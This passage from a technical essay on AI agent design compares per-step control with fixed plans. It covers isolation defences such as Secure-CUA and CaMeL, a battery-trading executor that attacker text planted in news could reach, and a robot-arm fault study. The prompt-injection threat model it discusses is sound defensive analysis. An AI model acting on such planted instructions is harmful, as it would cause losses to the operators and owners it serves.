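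Per-step control can use similar isolation. *Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) hides the untrusted parts of a web page from the model that chooses actions. At each step, this model writes a small program that fixes which questions to ask about the hidden text and how to use the answers. On 400 web tasks without attacks, three recent models with this isolation completed 53.55% on average, compared with 55.12% for ordinary per-step agents and 13.17% for a version of CaMeL that plans the whole task first. The isolated agent took about three times as long as the ordinary one. The comparison with CaMeL isn't entirely even, since CaMeL always used the older GPT-5 for planning.

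Other results on fixed plans are mixed. *AgentDyn* (2026) reports that defences based on an initial plan became much less useful on 60 tasks that required replanning. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) argues that a single plan can work for many computer tasks if the model foresees the possible starting states and failures. Claude solved about 73% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts. Better models may therefore lose less by planning first, but they still can't plan a task that depends on the contents of an email they haven't read.

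The battery's executor reads only prices and meter values during the day, so planted text can't reach it, although a false price could still trigger a bad sale. The harder problem is that an attacker could plant text in the news the model reads the evening before. The limits on the strategy then determine how much damage that text can do.

### Surprises

A fixed strategy can respond only to events its rules cover, and it may be out of date by the time one happens. In *Alpha*, Joy (2026) introduced faults while a simulated robot arm moved a block to a target. Llama 3, an older open model, planned the movements in half of the runs, and a fixed script planned them in the other half. Each Llama 3 run had the same starting positions and faults as a matching script run. The table shows how many runs succeeded.

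| Condition | Pairs of runs | Scripted planner | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Outdated position reading | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Slipping grip | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Movements shifted out of reach | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Outdated reading and slipping grip | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Corrupted plan | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 75 | 48 | 33 |

Excluding the corrupted-plan runs, both planners succeeded in the same 33 of 60 cases. These included all ten cases without a fault, so each planner succeeded in 23 of the 50 cases with one.

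In the corrupted-plan runs, Joy damaged the text Llama wrote, not the information it received. The scripted planner doesn't pass its plan on as text, so this fault couldn't affect it, and its 15 successes don't show that it is more robust to corruption. A schema check rejected Llama's damaged plans and the arm stayed still, which was safe but left the task undone.

Both planners wrote the whole plan once, without checking the scene again, so neither could pick up a block that had slipped. The study compares two sources of a fixed plan, so it can't show whether per-step control would have recovered. The outdated reading was also a mild fault, since the gripper could tolerate an error of 2.5 centimetres. The planners differed in safety despite their equal success. When the movements went out of reach, the safety monitor recorded incidents with Llama at all three shifts, but with the scripted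 planner only at the largest.

*Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) shows how a strong model can recover from failures when it controls a simulated robot directly. After an object slipped, GPT-6 Astra moved the arm back for a wider view, and after a sweep missed some beans, it swept lower. No one had to foresee these problems. But the simulation paused for the model at every step, and each correction used a frontier model's time and tokens. An executor can react within milliseconds if someone has anticipated the event and given it a suitable rule.

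The same work suggests a safety layer that checks each command against the robot's limits and interrupts a block of actions after a slip or collision. A battery executor could likewise pause and call the model during a price spike. The model could answer well within the quarter hour, but no one would have time to review its new strategy as carefully as one written the night before. The new strategy would therefore have to stay within limits the operator has already approved.
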